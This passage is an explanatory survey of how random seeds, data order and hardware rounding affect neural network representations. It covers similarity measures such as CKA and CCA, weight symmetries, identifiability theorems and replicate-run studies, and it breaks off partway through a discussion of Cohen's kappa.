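# How Much Learned Representations Depend on Random Seed and Training Order

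## What a seed and a data order fix, and what counts as the same representation

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, which is the input's representation at that layer. The network learns these representations during training, which starts from random weights and usually presents the data in a random order. Two teams that follow the same recipe with different random numbers therefore end up with different networks.

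Two networks with different starting weights may still perform equally well. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an image classifier from different starting weights, and each correctly labeled between 58.65% and 58.84% of the validation images. Networks with such similar scores may still compute their answers in different ways. This matters for interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, because researchers usually examine one network and want to know whether their findings hold for others.

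### How a training run proceeds

Each layer of a network consists of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes on the result, called its activation. Before training, the weights are random, so the network's outputs are useless.

Training changes the weights in many small steps. At each step, the training program runs the next batch of examples through the network and computes the loss, a number that grows with the error of the outputs. It then calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. A full pass through the data is called an epoch, and a copy of the weights saved during training is called a checkpoint.

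In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 14 million to 410 million weights on English text. Each run took 143,000 steps, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each run has 154 checkpoints, saved before training, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step. Including older runs, the collection has ten runs at each of five model sizes, with the same recipe but different seeds.

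### What the seed sets, and what it leaves open

A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and the same generator with the same seed gives the same numbers. The most familiar use of these numbers is to set a network's starting weights, also called the initialization. The program typically draws these weights from a bell curve centred on zero, with a width that depends on the number of connections into the layer, as *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) describes.

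The draws also set the data order. In the simplest case, the program shuffles the dataset before each epoch. Large language models need a more complex procedure. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a model of 1.6 billion weights that uses three generators: one picks which source (web pages, code, mathematics) supplies the next document, another orders the files within each source, and a third orders the documents within each file. Shuffling can also change the examples themselves. In the PolyPythias runs, the program shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so two seeds yield different sequences as well as a different order. Van der Wal and colleagues therefore prefer the term "batch composition".

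Many recipes add random operations during training. Dropout sets some units' outputs to zero at random to keep the network from fitting its training data too closely. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) lists it among the standard sources of variation. Image models often train on randomly cropped or flipped copies of each picture.

One seed may control every source of randomness, or each source may have its own. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) uses a "train seed" for the starting weights and a "data seed" for the order, so an experimenter can change one and keep the other fixed. A published seed can also control less than readers assume. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, the seed set the starting weights and dropout but wasn't passed to the shuffling code, so all three runs in each group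 trained on the data in the same order.

The random seed does not control hardware rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after almost every operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors split sums across thousands of parallel lanes and can combine the parts in a different order on each run.

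Training amplifies even last-digit differences. Summers and Dinneen trained a small image classifier twice, changing only one starting weight by the smallest amount the number format allows. After three epochs, the two copies had accuracies of 41.27% and 30.85%. Their final accuracies were close, at 90.12% and 90.0%, but over many such runs, final performance varied roughly as much as it did with different seeds.

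In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) found a milder effect in image generators. They trained 24 copies with every seed fixed, so that only rounding differed. The final weights typically differed by 5% to 6% of their total length (33% in one run), but the standard score for image quality varied only about a tenth as much as across fresh seeds. Rounding alone was enough to produce different networks, but how much else it changes depends on the setting.

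Engineers can remove the effect if they accept slower arithmetic. Donaghy and colleagues forced every sum into one fixed order, so an outsider can replay any training step on different hardware and get the same bits. At the largest scale, *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, as fully deterministic. Without such measures, a seed identifies a run only for a given machine and software. The same seed produces different random numbers on CPUs, Nvidia chips and Apple chips, and with ordinary data-loading code, changing the number of machines changes the data order.

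### Replicate runs and successors

A replicate run starts from scratch with the same recipe and a new seed. A successor starts from an existing model's weights and trains further. For example, a chatbot fine-tuned from a base model is a successor of that model, and each checkpoint in a run is a successor of the earlier ones.

The difference matters for reuse because it affects whether units with the same number correspond across networks. In a replicate, the numbering is arbitrary, because reordering a layer's units along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Nothing in the recipe ties unit 17 of one run to unit 17 of another. In a successor, unit 17 begins as the parent's unit 17 and changes with further training. Two runs that share their starting weights and differ only in data order are an intermediate case, since they start with the same numbering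 but share no training after step 0.

A model that starts from another model's weights can be expected to keep much of its representations, though this isn't guaranteed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning by reinforcement learning changes only about 5% to 30% of a model's parameters. But it warns that a model can keep most of a representation and still not keep it closely enough for a fixed classifier to work. It also warns that distillation, in which a small model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one, is a heavier intervention than ordinary fine-tuning. Readers can't tell from a version number whether a new model was trained from the old one's weights or from scratch.

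### Levels of sameness

To compare two networks, a researcher runs the same inputs through both and records the activations at a chosen layer in two tables, $R$ and $R'$, with one row per input and one column per unit. The tables will almost never be identical. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, make "the same" precise by asking which transformations may turn one table into the other. From strict to loose, the main possibilities are these:

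- Unit for unit: $R' = R$. Every unit responds to every input exactly as its counterpart does.
- Up to reordering: $R' = RP$, where $P$ only permutes the columns. Each unit has a twin, possibly in a different place.
- Up to rotation: $R' = RQ$ with $Q^\top Q = I$ (reflections count too). A unit in one network may correspond to a blend of many units in the other, but all distances and angles between inputs stay the same.
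- Up to any invertible linear map: $R' = RA$. The map may also stretch some directions and shrink others, so distances and angles can change.
- Same nearest neighbours: for every input, the same other inputs lie closest to it, whatever the exact distances.
- Same decodable information: anything that a reader of a given kind, such as a linear classifier, can predict from one representation it can also predict from the other.

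The first four are nested, each containing the one before, but nearest neighbours do not fit into this sequence. Take four inputs with activations (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1), and stretch the first axis threefold, which moves the first two to (3,0) and (−3,0). This is an invertible linear map, and a linear classifier gives the same answers as before if its first weight is divided by three. But the nearest neighbour of the input at (0,1) is now (0,−1), whereas before the stretch it was closest to the two inputs on the horizontal axis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) treats neighbourhoods as a separate level. It proposes that networks trained on different data and objectives converge on which inputs are near each other, but not necessarily on the distances between them.

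Decodable information depends on who does the decoding. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, define the information about a target $Y$ that a family of predictors can extract from a representation $Z$ as a drop in loss:

$$\text{usable information} = L_0 - L_Z,$$

where $L_0$ is the lowest loss that any member of the family can reach when it predicts $Y$ without seeing $Z$, and $L_Z$ is the lowest loss within reach once it sees $Z$. Two representations can look different to linear predictors and identical to more flexible ones. They can also agree about one task and differ elsewhere. Two networks that recognise dogs equally well may differ in whether they keep a record of the background.

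Researchers disagree about which level should count as "the same". One argument favours invertible linear maps, because the next layer begins with a linear step that can undo any such map and leave the output unchanged. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argued that this standard is too loose. If a layer has at least as many units as there are test inputs, a measure that ignores all invertible linear maps gives every full-rank representation the same score. Such a measure also ignores the scale of different directions, which affects training, and networks with different seeds tend to develop similar large directions. They concluded that a measure should ignore only rotation and overall scale. A claim about one particular neuron requires a measure that doesn't ignore rotation either, because rotation can mix that neuron's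 activity with that of others.

### Measures of similarity

The measure Kornblith and colleagues proposed, centered kernel alignment or CKA, has become a standard tool. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two networks' activations for the same inputs, with each column shifted to have mean zero. Linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F \,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

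where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator has a second reading. For every pair of inputs, take the dot product of their activations in one network, multiply it by the dot product in the other, and add up the results. CKA is therefore high when the two networks agree on which inputs resemble each other, and since rotation leaves dot products alone, it leaves CKA alone. The score runs from 0 to 1.

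CCA-type measures (canonical correlation analysis) find the weighted sums of units in each network that correlate most strongly with each other, then average those correlations. In the basic version, applying an invertible linear map to either representation doesn't change the score. On the four stretched inputs above, CCA gives 1 and linear CKA gives 0.78. Procrustes alignment finds the rotation that brings one table closest to the other and reports the distance that remains. Nearest-neighbour overlap, as *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) defines it, is the average fraction of an input's $k$ nearest neighbours that the two representations share.

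Model stitching joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trainable connector and measures how well the combined network performs. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) notes that the result depends on the task and the direction. A layer's input can always replace its output, because the layer itself can serve as the connector, but the reverse fails if the layer has discarded information. So Almudévar and Ortega require a good connector in both directions before they call two representations functionally similar.

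Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, proved that linear CKA also measures how similarly two networks can be decoded. It equals the average agreement between their best linear readouts across a range of possible targets, with a penalty on large readout weights. Because this is an average, a high score is possible even when agreement on a particular target is poor. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, observed that similarity measures disagree even on whether networks that differ only in their seed are similar.

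### Tools, and what a rotation does to them

Linear probes and steering vectors are two of the four interpretability tools that recur in the evidence. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. For an activation vector $h$, it computes a score $w \cdot h + b$ with fixed weights $w$ and a constant $b$. A steering vector is a direction that an experimenter adds to the activations to change the model's behaviour, for example to make a chatbot more or less likely to refuse a request.

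A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once, in the hope that each feature will match a concept a person can recognise. A crosscoder, as *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) defines it, learns one dictionary for several layers or models together, so every feature has a direction in each of them.

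Probes, steering vectors and ordinary dictionaries all consist of fixed coordinates in one model's activation space. A case with two inputs and two units shows what that means for another model. Network A gives the inputs the activations (1,0) and (−1,0), and network B gives them (0,1) and (0,−1). The columns already have mean zero, so

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y^\top X=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

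The numerator of CKA is $2^2 = 4$. The matrices $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$ each have a single non-zero entry, 2, so the denominator is $2 \times 2 = 4$ and CKA is 1.

A and B do not match unit by unit. In A, the first unit separates the inputs and the second outputs 0 for both, while in B these roles are swapped. A probe with weights (1,0), which reads only the first unit, scores +1 and −1 on the two inputs in A but 0 on both in B, so it cannot tell them apart there. A steering vector along A's first unit also fails in B, because it pushes along a direction that does not distinguish the inputs.

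B still contains the information, and rotating its activations a quarter turn clockwise recovers it. The rotation moves (0,1) to (1,0) and (0,−1) to (−1,0), after which A's probe works perfectly. Finding the rotation requires both networks' activations on the same inputs, but no labels. Swapping B's two units would also work here. If B's activations had instead been at 45 degrees, at about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, −0.71), no reordering could have matched the units, and a rotation would have been necessary. Without any rotation, A's probe would have scored 0.71 and −0.71, which is weaker but still correct. The score shrinks with the cosine of the angle between the two networks' activations, so a small rotation may go unnoticed, but a large one makes the probe fail.

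### Reuse across versions and audit of checkpoints

When a developer replaces a model, a team that monitors it with probes can keep the old probes, carry them over through a map such as the rotation above, or collect labelled data and train new ones. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Mukherjee, 2026) examines the second option, using unlabelled prompts to fit a map between the residual streams of two language models. The residual stream is the running sum of layer outputs that a transformer, the standard design for such models, passes from layer to layer. For successors, keeping the old probes unchanged is also worth testing because it takes the least work. It is much less likely to succeed for replicates, whose coordinates have no common origin.

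The other question is whether an auditor's findings about one checkpoint hold for the next, or whether the work must be repeated at every save. A later checkpoint in the same run inherits its coordinates from the earlier one, but they can drift. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that a probe trained at one checkpoint can lose accuracy after later updates. The model may no longer represent the property, or it may represent it along a direction the old probe does not detect. These two causes call for different responses, and an auditor can often tell them apart by training a new probe on the later checkpoint. If the new probe succeeds where the old one fails, the model still represents the property and the old probe is out of date.

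## What theory guarantees about networks that behave alike

Many changes to a network's weights, called symmetries, leave its output unchanged for every input. These symmetries show how different two networks can be while computing the same function.

### Symmetries of the weights

Roeder, Metz and Kingma note in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) that one symmetry is reordering hidden units along with their weights, which leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer of three hidden units has 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders, a layer of ten has 3,628,800, and the count for a layer of 512 has 1,167 digits. The counts multiply across layers, so a network with two hidden layers of ten units each has about 13 trillion equivalent versions.

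A ReLU unit passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so its weights can be rescaled without changing the network's outputs. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and constant term by a positive factor $c$ also multiplies its activation by $c$, and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ cancels the change. Suppose two ReLU units respond to four inputs with (2,1), (0,1), (1,2) and (1,0). Rescaling the first unit by a factor of 3 changes these activations to (6,1), (0,1), (3,2) and (3,0). The network's outputs stay the same, but linear CKA between the two versions is only 0.78. A CKA below 1 therefore does not prove that two networks compute different functions.

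Transformers also allow rotations of the residual stream, the vector that each block reads and adds its output to. Before each read, a normalization step called RMSNorm usually divides the vector by its overall size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, the gain. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved that once the gains are merged into the weights that follow, the whole stream can be rotated without changing the transformer's outputs.

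Let $h$ be the stream's vector, $N$ the normalization without gains and $Q$ a rotation. Multiplying every matrix that writes to the stream by $Q$ turns $h$ into $Qh$. Rotation preserves length, so $N(Qh) = Q\,N(h)$. Now replace every matrix $W$ that reads the stream with $WQ^\top$. The block then receives

$$WQ^\top N(Qh) = WQ^\top Q\,N(h) = W N(h),$$

which is what it received before. Because all blocks add to the same sum, the embeddings, every layer and the output step must share one rotation, as *ARO* (2026) points out.

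A network's internal vectors cannot be rotated freely while the gains stay in place, because the order of scaling and rotating matters. With gains of 2 and 1, scaling the vector (1,0) gives (2,0), and a quarter turn then gives (0,2). Turning first and then scaling gives (0,1). Engineers therefore multiply the gains into the neighbouring weight matrices before rotating, which leaves the outputs unchanged, as *QuaRot* (2024) describes.

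LayerNorm, another common normalization, needs one more step because it also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. For example, the subtraction turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), but if a rotation first moves (1, 1) to (1.41, 0), the subtraction gives (0.71, −0.71). Ashkboos and colleagues build the subtraction into the matrices that write to the residual stream, and the rotation then works. The rotation does not work in designs that normalize a block's result just before adding it to the stream, because the gains then act directly on what enters the stream, as *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows.

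The hidden units inside a feed-forward block have less freedom. The activation function acts on each unit separately, so reordering the units preserves the network's function, but a general rotation does not. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) combines the two symmetries in one proof, rotating the residual stream and reordering the hidden units. Based on these symmetries alone, it makes sense to look for a feed-forward unit's counterpart in another network, but a single coordinate of the residual stream is no more special than any other direction. Finding out whether separately trained transformers do differ by a rotation requires measurement.

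Networks that compute the same function can even differ in the width of their residual stream. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) notes that replacing $Q$ with a rectangular matrix with orthonormal columns gives a wider network with the same function.

### Equal outputs and the final layer

For the last layer, a theorem limits how far two networks with equal outputs can differ. It covers networks that end in a softmax, the standard way to turn scores into probabilities. Let $f(x)$ be the embedding of input $x$, meaning the $M$ numbers that the network computes just before its output step. Each possible label $y$ has its own learned vector of $M$ numbers, the unembedding $g(y)$. The network's probability for the label is

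$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}.$$

In a language model, $x$ is the text so far and $y$ is a candidate for the next token. Roeder and colleagues list GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and many image classifiers among the models of this form.

The theorem also needs a diversity condition, which Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) give in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* The condition uses the differences $g_0(y) = g(y) - g(y_0)$, where $y_0$ is a chosen reference label. For some $M$ labels, the vectors $g_0(y)$ must be linearly independent, so that none is a weighted sum of the others. The embeddings must meet the same condition with a reference input $x_0$. The condition on labels requires at least $M+1$ of them. GPT-2 easily has enough, with about 50,000 tokens and far shorter embeddings. A classifier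 with ten classes and an embedding of 512 numbers does not, because ten labels yield only nine differences.

Suppose that one model, $(f, g)$, satisfies the condition and that another, $(f', g')$, gives every label the same probability on every input. Then there is an invertible matrix $A$ such that

$$f(x) = A f'(x) \quad\text{and}\quad g_0(y) = A^{-\top} g_0'(y)$$

for all inputs and labels. The proof takes five steps.

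1. Take the logarithm of $p(y\mid x)$ and subtract the logarithm of $p(y_0\mid x)$. The sum in the denominator is the same for both labels, so it cancels and leaves $f(x)\cdot g_0(y)$.
2. The two models have equal probabilities, so $f(x)\cdot g_0(y) = f'(x)\cdot g_0'(y)$ for every input and label.
3. Choose $M$ labels for which the vectors $g_0(y)$ are linearly independent. Make these vectors the columns of a matrix $L$, and make the other model's vectors for the same labels the columns of $L'$. The $M$ equations from step 2 become $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$.
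4. Independent columns make $L$ invertible, so $f(x) = A f'(x)$ with $A = L^{-\top}L'^\top$. This matrix does not depend on $x$.
5. The first model's embeddings span all $M$ dimensions. They could not do so if $A$ collapsed any direction, so $A$ is invertible. Putting $f = Af'$ into step 2 gives the relation between the unembeddings.

Every linear probe on one model's final embedding therefore has an exact counterpart on the other's. If the probe computes $w\cdot f(x) + b$, the weights $A^\top w$ with the same bias give the same score when applied to $f'(x)$. Distances and angles between embeddings can differ, because $A$ need not be a rotation. The two networks can have different architectures, as long as they share a label set and embedding dimension.

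### Why nearly equal outputs are not enough

Separately trained networks almost never have identical probabilities, so in practice the theorem matters only if something similar holds for small differences. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p'(y\mid x)},$$

averaged over inputs. It is zero only when the probabilities agree. It is also closely tied to training, since the standard loss for classifiers and language models equals the KL divergence from the data to the model plus a constant.

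Nielsen and colleagues proved that a small KL divergence between two models guarantees nothing about the linear similarity of their representations. Their construction starts with a model whose unembeddings all have the same length $\rho$ and whose embeddings each point more towards one label's unembedding than towards any other. A second model has the same unembeddings but assigns some of them to different labels. Each input's embedding moves with its label's unembedding, so the angle between them stays the same. As $\rho$ grows, both models give the same label a probability approaching 1 for every input, and the KL divergence goes to zero. The embeddings do not change, so they stay just as dissimilar.

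A case with four labels and two dimensions is small enough to check by hand. Each label has one input. The input's embedding is the direction shown in the table, and the label's unembedding is $\rho$ times that direction. Model B swaps the directions for dog and truck.

| Label | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| car | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| cat | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| dog | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| truck | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |

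No linear map turns A's embeddings into B's, because such a map would have to keep (1,0) and (0,1) fixed. It would then keep every vector fixed, including those for dog and truck.

For the picture of a car, the scores for car, cat, dog and truck are $(\rho, 0, -\rho, 0)$ in A and $(\rho, 0, 0, -\rho)$ in B. The models disagree only about which wrong answers are less likely. The other three inputs follow the same pattern, so the average KL divergence is

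$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{\rho\,(1-e^{-\rho})}{e^{\rho}+2+e^{-\rho}}.$$

| $\rho$ | Probability of the correct label | KL divergence | Linear CKA of the embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.907 | 0.129 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 0.015 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 0.99999 | 0.00007 | 0.5 |

The difference affects whether a linear probe can separate vehicles from animals. In A, subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives +1 for car and truck and −1 for cat and dog, so a linear probe separates them perfectly. In B, car and truck lie on opposite sides of the origin, and so do cat and dog, so no straight line separates the two groups, and even a new linear probe trained on B's own embeddings would fail.

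KL divergence misses this because it weights each label's difference in log-probability by the label's probability. At $\rho = 12$, the probability of "dog" for the car picture is about $e^{-24}$ in A and $e^{-12}$ in B. The logarithms differ by 12, but the label is so unlikely that this difference adds almost nothing to the divergence. The theorem's proof, by contrast, uses the log-probabilities of $M+1$ labels, however unlikely they are. Language models have many unlikely labels, since only a few tokens are plausible in most contexts.

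When Nielsen and colleagues raised $\rho$ from 3 to 18 in a simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001, while the mean CCA correlation between the embeddings never rose above 0.001. They also proved a version of the result for training loss. If each input has only one correct label, two models can both have losses arbitrarily close to zero even though no linear map relates their embeddings.

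### Distances that do limit the difference

Nielsen and colleagues then defined a distance between output distributions that gives unlikely labels their due. For each label $y$, its main term is

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_x\!\left[\frac{\log p(y\mid x)}{\psi(y)}-\frac{\log p'(y\mid x)}{\psi'(y)}\right]},$$

where $\psi(y)$ is the standard deviation, across inputs, of $\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y_0\mid x)$ in the first model, and $\psi'(y)$ is the same for the second. The full distance takes the largest such value over the labels, along with similar terms for the reference label and for variation across labels instead of inputs. If it is at most $\varepsilon$, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most $2M\varepsilon$, on a scale where 0 means a perfect match up to a restricted kind of linear map.

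This bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$. That threshold falls from 0.25 for embeddings of two numbers to about 0.00012 for embeddings of 4,096, so the guarantee becomes harder to use as models grow.

Nielsen and colleagues also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with embeddings of only two numbers. The cluster for trucks lay between those for automobiles and ships in one run, and between those for automobiles and horses in another. The two runs had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean CCA correlation of only 0.55. The swapped clusters resemble the construction in the proof, but the pair is not an instance of the theorem because its KL divergence was about 1.13, far from small. The distance between the runs was about 1.55, too large for the bound to be informative. An embedding of two numbers also forces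 ten classes into a tight arrangement that a normal classifier doesn't need.

A second experiment gave some support to the idea that larger networks agree more. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks to classify points in a plane by their angle, with 4, 6, 10 or 18 labels. They used 20 seeds at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, and kept the networks with over 90% accuracy. In wider networks, both the distance between outputs and the dissimilarity of the embeddings were smaller on average and varied less between seeds. Roeder and colleagues had earlier reported a similar trend on simulated and real data, where embeddings came closer to a linear relation with more data, larger networks and longer training.

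In a follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) use a simpler distance. They take each model's logits, the scores before the softmax, and shift them to have mean zero. The logit distance $d$ is the square root of the average squared difference between the two models' shifted logit vectors. They proved that the mean CCA correlation is at least $1 - d^2/(M\mu)$, where $\mu$ measures how much the logits vary in their weakest direction. In the car-and-truck example, $d$ is $1.41\rho$, so it rises from 4.2 to 17 while the KL divergence falls towards zero.

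KL divergence does limit the logit distance if no label's probability ever falls below some floor $\tau$, but the limit is loose:

$$d^2 \le \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

With 50,000 tokens, the probability floor can be at most 1/50,000, which makes the factor multiplying the KL divergence at least 23 million. Even a divergence of 0.001 would then allow a squared logit distance of 23,000.

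The gap between the two measures also appeared in trained networks. Nielsen and colleagues trained teacher networks to recognise 33 kinds of bird and, from the same embedding, an attribute such as the colour of the crest. They trained student networks to imitate the teachers' outputs for the bird classes. Students that minimised KL divergence named the bird correctly 93% of the time, slightly more often than their teachers. But a linear probe on their embeddings identified the attribute only 6% of the time, compared with 92% for the teachers and 3% for guessing. For students that matched the teachers' logits, the probe identified the attribute 72% or 75% of the time, depending on the exact loss.

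This is a strong warning against inferring shared concepts from shared predictions, but it does not apply directly to replicate runs. The teachers were trained with attribute labels and the students were not, whereas replicates learn from the same labels. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have found linear similarity between networks trained with the standard loss, and suggest that the early phase of training may be one cause.

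### Middle layers and the solutions training reaches

All these results concern the last layer. Nielsen and colleagues describe the equivalent problem for earlier layers as open. Equal outputs alone do not guarantee similar hidden layers, as shown by two linear networks that both turn $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(4x_1, 4x_2)$. Network C multiplies the two numbers by 1 and 4 in its first layer and by 4 and 1 in its second. Network D applies the same two layers in reverse order. The hidden layer therefore holds $(x_1, 4x_2)$ in C and $(4x_1, x_2)$ in D. If the two inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, linear CKA between these hidden layers is only 0.12.

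If a linear network applies $W_1$ and then $W_2$, replacing them with $T^{-1}W_1$ and $W_2T$, for any invertible matrix $T$, leaves the output unchanged. Whether replicates have aligned hidden layers therefore depends on which of these solutions training reaches. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) shows that almost all of the best solutions for linear networks have unaligned hidden layers, but that training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) leads to aligned ones. SGD is the standard method of training on small random batches, and the hypothesis in the title is that large models converge on similar representations.

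The cause is noise. If the labels contain random errors, individual examples still produce nonzero gradients after the average loss has reached its minimum. Earlier work found that SGD with a finite step size behaves as if it minimised the loss plus a penalty on the average squared size of these gradients. In the example above, with label noise of equal strength in both outputs, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. This sum is 34 for networks C and D, but 16 for a network that multiplies by 2 everywhere, so the penalty favours the balanced network whether training starts from C or D. The hidden layer can then vary only by a rotation, which CKA ignores.

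The result differs under gradient flow, an idealisation in which training follows the average loss in infinitely small steps. For each coordinate in the example, the squared second-layer weight minus the squared first-layer weight then never changes. This difference is 15 for the first coordinate of C and −15 for that of D, so the two networks stay different. Under gradient flow, the initialization therefore permanently affects the hidden layers, whereas the noise in SGD removes this effect.

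In the full theorem, the two networks may have different widths, depths and starting weights, and may even receive differently transformed versions of the same inputs. Every layer of one is then aligned with every layer of the other, up to rotation and overall scale. The proof relies on these assumptions:

- The trainable part of each network is linear, and any layers before and after it are fixed, invertible matrices.
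- Every layer is at least as wide as the rank of the mapping to be learned, which is the number of independent directions in its output.
- The correct labels are a linear function of the input plus noise that affects every output direction and does not depend on the input.
- The gradient penalty is an accurate model of SGD, in the limit of a vanishing step size.
- Training reaches a global minimum of the loss with this penalty.

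Ziyin and Chuang list several ways to break the alignment. One is weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights slightly at each step. But their counterexample compares networks that receive differently transformed inputs. In their formula, the weights depend, apart from rotations, only on the target mapping, the input transformation and the number of layers. Replicate runs share all three, so their corresponding layers would still match. Other causes could misalign replicates. For example, a run could get stuck at a saddle point, where the gradient vanishes before the loss reaches its minimum, or the minima could be too sharp for SGD with realistic step sizes to settle in.

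The assumption about noise fits language models least well. Ziyin and Chuang note that the alignment is lost if the size of the prediction errors depends on the input. In text it clearly does, since some contexts almost determine the next token and others allow hundreds. The theorem also describes only the end point of training, so it doesn't estimate how many steps SGD needs to erase the differences between two initializations.

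## Whole representations compared across repeated training runs

The theorems leave open whether separately trained networks end up with similar hidden layers, so researchers measure the similarity. They train a network several times using the same recipe but different seeds, then compare whole layers or final outputs.

### An early disagreement about image classifiers

Li and colleagues found that some features appeared reliably in several of their four image classifiers, while others appeared in only one. Small groups of units often spanned the same directions of activation space in different networks, although the individual units differed.

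Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, reported much less agreement. They described each unit by the list of its activations on a set of test images. They count a group of units in one network as matching a group in another if every unit's list is close to a weighted sum of the other group's lists, with an error of at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the list's length as a vector. Their algorithm starts with all units in both layers, removes each unit whose list can't be approximated this closely from the units left in the other layer, and repeats until there are none left to remove. The similarity score is the share of units that remain.

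Wang and colleagues trained five copies of each of several standard image classifiers. Most convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, had very low similarity scores between copies, and in deep networks the scores were almost zero. Layers near the input and output often scored higher, which Wang and colleagues attributed to the copies sharing the same images and labels.

The score is strict, however. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, a unit counts only if the other network accounts for at least about 94% of its squared activation, so a unit at 90% adds nothing to the score. Each removal also makes the remaining units harder to reproduce, so a few poorly matched units can lead to the removal of every unit in a layer. Wang and colleagues asked whether the networks had really learned different representations or whether their own measure was the wrong one.

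Ding and colleagues showed how much the measured difference between training runs depends on the choice of measure. They compared BERT language models pre-trained with different seeds, using the distances between layers within a single model as a reference. Under PWCCA, a form of CCA that gives more weight to directions that account for more of the activations, layer 7 of one model was farther from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer in its own model. Under CKA, layer 7 was closer to its counterpart in the other model than to layer 4 or layer 10 of its own model. Procrustes distance gave a result between these two.

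The favourable CKA result is weaker evidence than it looks, because CKA barely registers small directions. Ding and colleagues deleted a layer's principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them, starting with the smallest. They recorded how many they could delete before the damaged layer was farther from the original than a replicate's layer was. They also trained linear probes to classify the sentiment of film reviews from the damaged layer. For the last layer, where the intact representation gave 80% accuracy and guessing gives 50%, the results were as follows:

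| Measure | Components deleted before the damage exceeded the gap between seeds | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

Measured by CKA, two replicates differ about as much as a layer differs from a copy of itself with nearly all its directions removed. But when Ding and colleagues trained new probes on each replicate, accuracy depended strongly on the layer and only weakly on the seed.

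### Fifty runs of one language-model recipe

PolyPythias, by van der Wal and colleagues, allows a broader comparison, with fifty runs, 45 of them new, of models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. Among models of the same size, accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks was consistent across seeds, with two exceptions. But on four of the eight benchmarks, no model did better than guessing, so the agreement between seeds on those four is uninformative.

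The models' individual answers agreed less than their accuracies did. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's answers with those of seed 0 using Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

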